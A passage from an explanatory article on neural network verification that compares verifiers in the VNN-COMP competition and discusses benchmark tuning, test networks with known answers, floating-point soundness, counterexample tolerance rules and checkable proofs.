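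König also asked whether GPUs are worth their price. Renting a GPU machine cost about 47 times as much per hour as renting a small machine without one, so König cut the GPU tools' time limit from an hour to about 77 seconds. α,β-CROWN still solved 2,245 MNIST instances, two fewer than before, so the longer time limit had added very little. The price comparison is rough because it uses prices for machines similar to the ones in the experiments.

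A verifier's ranking may not reflect how much it adds to the other tools. In the 2022 competition, α,β-CROWN solved 312 instances on the convolutional and residual networks, and Marabou solved 122. But Marabou solved 36 instances that no other tool did, compared with 15 for α,β-CROWN, so it added more to what the other tools could solve together.

Among the GPU tools alone, α,β-CROWN was far more dominant in that competition than in König's tests. König attributes this to the competition using only 17 networks for local robustness of image classifiers, compared with 79 in König's study. Another reason is probably that the competitors had tuned their tools to the benchmarks and König had not.

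### Tuning, and a verifier written with an AI agent

Developers can study the competition's networks and the kinds of property to be verified before they submit their tools. Kaulen and colleagues point out that teams choose their settings before the organisers publish the final test sets, and benchmark proposers must supply a script that generates instances from a random seed. This makes it harder to tune a tool to particular images, but it does not help with ACAS Xu, which uses the same 186 instances each time.

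Teams tune their tools to the benchmarks to different degrees. NNV's developers choose a different sequence of methods depending on the benchmark. The α,β-CROWN team publishes a separate competition version and tells people to use the main version for anything except reproducing the competition results. NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no tuning. The ranking therefore reflects both the tools and their developers' knowledge of the benchmarks, and someone with a new network and default settings may see a different order.

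Vibecheck's second place raises a similar issue. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using Opus 4.8. Bak described the work in a blog post, *Verifying neural networks with vibe coding* (July 2026). Vibecheck combines most of the field's established techniques, including zonotopes, star sets, integer programming and CROWN-style bounds with adjustable slopes. It also adds a GPU-based branch-and-bound solver that its developers describe as "maybe new".

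It reached 97 per cent of α,β-CROWN's score in the regular track and also came second in the extended track, with 574 points out of 600. The same university's older tool, nnenum, came 11th. So an AI agent can help produce a verifier within months that beats almost all the tools research groups have developed over years.

The competition probably made this easier. Its benchmarks are public and use common formats, and results from earlier years show which instances are solvable. An agent can change the code, run the benchmarks and see at once whether the change helped. But Bak is one of the competition's two general chairs and has worked on verifiers for years, so the result does not show that a newcomer could do the same.

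Developing a tool this way could also fit it closely to the benchmarks. Vibecheck fell behind on two sets that were new in 2026 and required difficult proofs. It proved 22 instances of Challenging Certified Training, compared with 27 for α,β-CROWN, and 34 instances of the "isomorphic" ACAS Xu set, compared with 46. These problems may just be harder, and two sets are too few to settle the question. Running both tools on networks that neither team has seen would be a better test.

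### What the organisers plan to change

Ladner and colleagues give three purposes for the competition: to make existing approaches easier to compare, to bring researchers together and to help shape the field's direction. It has clearly helped with comparison. Despite the criticisms, König credits it with covering more networks and tools than earlier comparisons. The organisers also publish every tool's result on every instance, so anyone can calculate a ranking with different scoring.

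The competition has also pushed developers towards common standards. The first version of VNN-LIB had no well-defined syntax, so each team wrote its own parser, and these parsers differed in what they accepted. VNN-LIB 2.0 comes with a formal grammar and ready-made parsers. All 24 regular benchmarks in 2026 offered their properties in the new version, and the organisers want to use it exclusively from 2027.

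Several of their other ideas address weaknesses in the ranking. They want to reduce tuning and to score some benchmarks to track progress from year to year. The present scores can't show that progress because they depend on each year's best tool and a changing set of benchmarks.

The organizers are also considering a mode in which tools receive many instances at once. A tool that uses one processor core per instance now leaves the other 63 cores of the largest machine idle. König notes that such tools may be more efficient if they run many instances in parallel, so a batch mode could improve their results without any change to their algorithms.

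The cost of renting cloud machines is another concern, since the time limits for all 30 benchmarks add up to almost 148 hours per tool. The organisers have published their evaluation software so that teams can test entries on their own servers, which would also make it easier to stop renting.

A "holds" verdict currently earns ten points unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. In the long term, the organisers want every tool that reports "holds" to supply a proof.

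## Networks with known answers and the correctness of verifiers

Nobody can confirm most "holds" verdicts on the standard benchmarks until verifiers supply proofs of them. If every tool misses a counterexample, the false "holds" verdicts count as correct.

Agreement between verifiers is some evidence that their results are correct. On ACAS Xu, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck all report that the property holds for the same 139 instances. But verifiers share methods and sometimes code. Ladner and colleagues mention that SuperSimple computes its bounds with auto_LiRPA, a library written by the α,β-CROWN team, so a bug in that library could cause errors in both tools. Researchers have therefore started to build test networks whose correct answers they know in advance.

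### Hidden counterexamples

SoundnessBench, proposed by the α,β-CROWN team, tests whether a verifier wrongly reports that a violated property holds. Its 50 instances from 2025 are all violated, and its developers designed some of the counterexamples to be hard for attacks such as PGD to find.

In the first section, an attack could miss a violation on the two-neuron network because the violating inputs filled only one twentieth of the range. Counterexamples can be much harder to find when there are more inputs. If each of ten inputs had to lie within one twentieth of its range, a random start would succeed about once in 10 trillion tries. A sound verifier would still never return "holds", because its bounds must include the violating outputs.

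The SoundnessBench network has 1.7 million parameters and about 12,000 inputs. According to Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for all 50 instances in 2025. NeuralSAT found counterexamples for 30 and wrongly reported that the properties hold for 12 others. CORA found none and wrongly reported that 18 properties hold. NeuralSAT and CORA came second and fourth in the competition that year, so a high rank does not guarantee soundness.

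α,β-CROWN's perfect score is less informative because its own team proposed the benchmark. Any team that knows every instance is violated can also avoid mistakes by never answering "holds".

### Logic formulas as networks

SAT ReLU, by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, includes both properties that hold and properties that are violated. It uses the idea behind the NP-completeness proof from the first section. Manino generated 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, and encoded each as a network with a single hidden layer. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs and c + 2v hidden neurons. The largest formulas have 100 variables.

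Each input ranges from 0 to 1. A counterexample must make the first output at least 1, which means the formula is true, and the second output at most 0, which means every input is exactly 0 or 1. The property is therefore violated if and only if the formula is satisfiable.

The 2025 results were:

| Tool | Proved, of 50 | Counterexamples, of 50 | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 50 | 0 |
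| CORA | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 9 | 50 | 0 |
| nnenum | 9 | 35 | 0 |
| NNV | 2 | 16 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 0 | 10 | 33 |

SobolBox samples inputs, and a random point between 0 and 1 is almost never exactly 0 or 1. Its developers have since added a search mode for such problems that rounds the samples and never reports "holds".

CORA and NeuralSAT got every answer right on the SAT ReLU networks but made 30 mistakes between them on SoundnessBench. The SAT ReLU networks are small and have only one hidden layer, so verifying them uses much less of a verifier's code than verifying a large convolutional network does. A perfect score on one set of known answers is weak evidence that a verifier is correct on a different kind of network.

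### Networks built to be robust

Violated instances can expose an unsound verifier, but they cannot measure how well it proves things. For that, researchers need properties that are known to hold and are still difficult to prove. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, present a program called VeriStress-GT that generates them. Its main constructions are:

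- **Constant on the box.** If x lies between p and q, then ReLU(p − x) + ReLU(x − q) is always 0. Neurons like these turn the whole input box into a single point, so any network that follows gives one fixed output.
- **Paired biases.** The difference ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c) is never negative if b > c. But if s lies between −1 and 1, b is 0.1 and c is 0, a verifier that bounds the two terms separately has to allow −1.
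- **Exclusive pairs.** The numbers x + 0.1 and −x + 0.1 cannot both be negative, and the larger is always at least 0.1. If x lies between −1 and 1, each ReLU can be 0 when considered alone, so separate bounds miss this.
- **Corners.** A sum of ReLUs with positive weights is convex, so its maximum over a box is at one of the corners. Checking every corner gives the exact maximum if only a few inputs matter.
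- **Contraction.** Each layer shrinks the difference between any two inputs by a fixed factor. With a factor of 0.9, at most 12 per cent of the original difference remains after 20 layers.
- **Exact radius.** A mixed-integer solver computes the distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. The network is robust at any smaller radius.

The last construction gives the least certain answers because it depends on a solver that rounds its calculations. The answers for the other five follow from short mathematical arguments. Further constructions use attention and polynomial activation functions.

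Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 instances, allowing ten minutes for each. A dash means the tool does not support the networks.

| Construction | Instances | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | Marabou | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraction | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Paired biases | 46 | 36 | 35 | 36 | 34 | 31 |
| Attention | 35 | 35 | 35 | 17 | – | – |
| Exact radius | 31 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 19 | 24 |
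| Corners | 22 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 12 | – |
| Polynomial | 22 | 16 | 11 | 0 | – | – |
| Exclusive pairs | 14 | 13 | 6 | 14 | 2 | – |
| Constant on the box | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | – |
| Total | 225 | 193 | 188 | 160 | 122 | 105 |

α,β-CROWN has the highest total, but NeuralSAT and nnenum both beat it on the exact-radius instances, and PyRAT was the only tool to solve every exclusive pair. The experiments ran on 32 processor cores without a GPU, which probably put α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage.

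The tools that supported the constant-on-the-box instances took about five seconds on each, regardless of the size of the rest of the network. All the special neurons in these instances are stable and output 0, so even interval bounds are exact.

Troxell and colleagues also tried to measure what makes an instance difficult. They estimated five quantities for each one: the smallest margin found by sampling, how far the interval bound falls below that margin, the share of unstable neurons, the number of different slopes within the box, and the effective number of inputs that affect the margin. If g is the gradient of the margin, the last quantity is the average of

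‖g‖₁² / ‖g‖₂².

This is 1 if only one input matters and r if r inputs matter equally.

On the last 16 of a standard set of 90 MNIST instances, the interval bounds fell short of the sampled margin by at least 200,000 times the margin's size, far more than on the other 74, so loose bounds are the likely obstacle on those 16. On the harder OVAL set from 2021, seven instances that at most two verifiers could prove all had an effective number of inputs above 1,000, more than twice the highest value in the MNIST set. When few inputs mattered, unstable neurons had little effect on the number of timeouts, which may help explain why they predicted solving time imperfectly on the MNIST networks of Tjeng and colleagues. These are correlations, and the five quantities may not cover everything that makes a proof slow.

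The known answers also exposed mistakes. At 99.9 per cent of the exact radius, several verifiers reported violations that do not exist, mostly because of the numerical tolerances they allow. Troxell and colleagues then set the radius above the exact one, so that the property was violated, and found a bug that made a popular verifier answer "holds". The bug was in how the verifier handled "or" conditions on the output. Robustness involves such a condition because a counterexample may give the highest score to the first wrong class, or the second, or any other. The developers have since fixed it.

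### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Even a verifier without bugs usually proves something about a mathematical function, while the deployed network is a program that rounds. Most machine learning software uses 32-bit floating-point numbers. These can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, but only even numbers just above it. The result of an addition can therefore depend on the order:

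(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

In the first line, 16,777,217 rounds to 16,777,216 and the 1 disappears. With 64-bit numbers, both lines give 1, so the result depends on precision as well as order.

A neuron may add up hundreds of products. The order in which they are added depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the program handles at once. It can also change from run to run on parallel hardware.

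*No Soundness in the Real World* distinguishes theoretical soundness from practical soundness. A theoretically sound verifier computes bounds that contain the network's exact real-number output, while a practically sound one computes bounds that contain every output the deployed program can produce.

Many verifiers guard against their own rounding errors by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, but this gives only theoretical soundness. A verifier that follows the order in the second line above needs no rounding and gets the interval [1, 1], which contains the true answer but misses the 0 that a program using the other order would output. If the verifier follows the first line instead, it rounds the sum outwards to the range from 16,777,216 to 16,777,218 and ends with the interval [0, 2], which contains both results.

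The paper proves that interval arithmetic gives a safe lower bound if it adds numbers in the order that produces the lowest possible result, and a safe upper bound if it uses the order that produces the highest. Other orders carry no such guarantee. Simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, do not always find the right order, and the paper conjectures that finding it is NP-hard. More advanced methods such as CROWN and zonotopes have the same problem, because they must also add numbers in some order.

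The paper then tests ten verifier configurations on MNIST networks altered so that their behaviour depends on how the computer runs them. None of the configurations was practically sound. The altered networks were designed as a worst case. Rounding normally changes an ordinary network's scores only slightly, so a proof with a comfortable margin probably still applies. The danger is greater if an attacker supplied the network or the margin is tiny.

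Verifying with exact arithmetic would not help, since the deployed program would still round. A verifier could be practically sound if the program always performed its operations in the same order and the verifier copied that order, the precision and the rounding rules.

### Verifying the code itself

Another option is to verify the program's source code. Software verifiers already do this for ordinary programs, and they model floating-point arithmetic operation by operation. Manino, Farias and colleagues tested eight of these verifiers on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 C programs with known answers (*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, 2025). The programs range from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters.

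One example is the SoftSign activation function, x / (|x| + 1), which never decreases as x increases. In 32-bit arithmetic it sometimes does:

| Input | 32-bit output |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.9375 |
| 15.00000286 | 0.93749994 |

For the second input, the denominator should be 16.00000286, but representable numbers are further apart there, so it rounds up to 16.00000381. The larger denominator makes the result too small. A verifier that assumes real arithmetic would prove that the function never decreases, which is false of the program.

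Manino and colleagues could establish many of the right answers by brute force. A function of one 32-bit number has only about 4.3 billion possible inputs, few enough for a computer to try them all. For other programs, including a category of SAT ReLU networks, they knew the answer from how they had built the program.

On average, the software verifiers gave correct answers for 11 per cent of the programs and wrong answers for 3 per cent, so about a fifth of their answers were wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Giving them explicit code for mathematical functions such as tanh made little difference.

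Current tools either handle large networks but ignore the deployed program's rounding, or model the rounding but rarely finish. The second group may improve now that developers have a common benchmark. Most of the tools improved greatly after Manino and colleagues released an earlier version of it, and the main software verification competition has included the new version since its 2026 edition.

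### When a counterexample counts

Rounding also affects the competition's rankings. While preparing the 2025 results, the organisers found that some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another, as Wu explained in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* (2025). They therefore published two sets of results. One accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property with no tolerance when they reran it, and the other allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

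The tolerance increased the number of wrong answers, because every accepted counterexample refutes any "holds" verdict on the same instance. The last column shows the benchmark that accounts for each tool's increase:

| Tool | Wrong, no tolerance | Wrong, tolerance 10⁻⁶ | Source of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | safeNLP |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | SoundnessBench |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | CIFAR-100 |
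| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | SoundnessBench |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | MetaRoom (indoor images) |

The tolerance had a large effect on the scores for individual benchmarks. NNV reported that 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances hold, while α,β-CROWN had counterexamples for 29, so the two must have contradicted each other on at least 19 instances. Without the tolerance, NNV received no penalty and scored 100 on this benchmark, ahead of α,β-CROWN with 68, but with the tolerance it scored zero. This one change explains why NNV and nnenum swapped places under the alternative scoring, which left all other places unchanged.

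The strict rule also let contradictory answers earn points. On safeNLP, which has only 1,080 instances, it credited SobolBox with 795 "holds" verdicts and α,β-CROWN with 647 counterexamples, so at least 362 instances counted as both holding and violated. On SoundnessBench, the 30 false "holds" verdicts from NeuralSAT and CORA also earned points under the strict rule, because the scoring did not use the known answers. The organisers say they will explore using those answers in future.

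For 2026, the organisers introduced a compromise. A counterexample's input must now lie exactly within the permitted set, and the organisers run the network on it with fixed software versions. The counterexample earns full points if the output violates the property to within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, but it refutes other tools' "holds" verdicts only if the violation is exact.

This stops a borderline counterexample from penalising a correct proof. But two tools can still earn ten points each on the same instance, one for "holds" and the other for "violated", even though at least one of them is wrong about the mathematical network. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed software rounds too, so a different version could classify a borderline counterexample differently.

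Under the new rule, the organisers counted 94 wrong answers for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, 14 for SuperSimple, 10 for ACT and 1 for α,β-CROWN. These totals can include both false "holds" verdicts and "violated" verdicts without a valid counterexample. They still omit any false "holds" verdict that no other tool refutes.

### Proofs that another program can check

One safeguard that takes little computation is to run the network on sample inputs and check that every neuron's value lies within the verifier's bounds. ACT does this to detect bugs. A value outside the bounds proves that something is wrong, but even if the test passes, the bounds could still be wrong for untested inputs.

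A proof-producing verifier goes further by recording why a property holds, so that a separate and much simpler program can check its reasoning. The two-neuron network from the first section shows what such a record can contain:

y = ReLU(x) − 2 · ReLU(x − 0.5), with x between −1 and 1.

The verifier proved y ≤ 0.6 by splitting on the sign of x. In the case x ≥ 0, the output is y = x − 2a₂, where a₂ is the second neuron's output, and the relaxation provides two inequalities:

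a₂ ≥ 0 and a₂ ≥ x − 0.5.

The proof for this case is a pair of multipliers, 1 and 1. Multiplying each inequality by its number and adding them gives 2a₂ ≥ x − 0.5, so

y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

The checker has to confirm that the two cases cover every x, that the inequalities follow from the network, and that the sums are right. The check does not depend on how the verifier found the multipliers. If the multipliers were 0 and 2 instead, the bound would be y ≤ 1 − x, which can be as large as 1. That bound is true but too weak, so the checker would reject the proof. As long as no multiplier is negative, a bad choice of multipliers cannot make a false property pass.

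For a larger network, the proof contains the whole tree of splits and a set of multipliers for every final case, so its size grows with the length of the search. On ACAS Xu property 1, Reluplex needed an average of about 37,000 splits per proved network, and each network has 305 equations. With one multiplier per equation in each final case, a proof would contain about 11 million numbers, or roughly 90 megabytes, not counting the reasons for any bounds the search tightened. That is manageable, but proofs for the OVAL networks would be much larger, because those searches produced hundreds of thousands of cases with thousands of neurons each.

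Verifiers like α,β-CROWN could record their slopes and split multipliers in the same way. A checker could then compute each bound once without repeating the optimisation. But the checker would have to control rounding, so it could not simply rerun the same GPU code.

Ladner and colleagues report that research on generating proofs is growing. A checker that reads the property file independently should also catch mistakes like the "or" bug, since the proof would be missing a case for some of the wrong classes. The proof would still apply only to the mathematical network, and not to the deployed program, unless it also accounted for how that program rounds.
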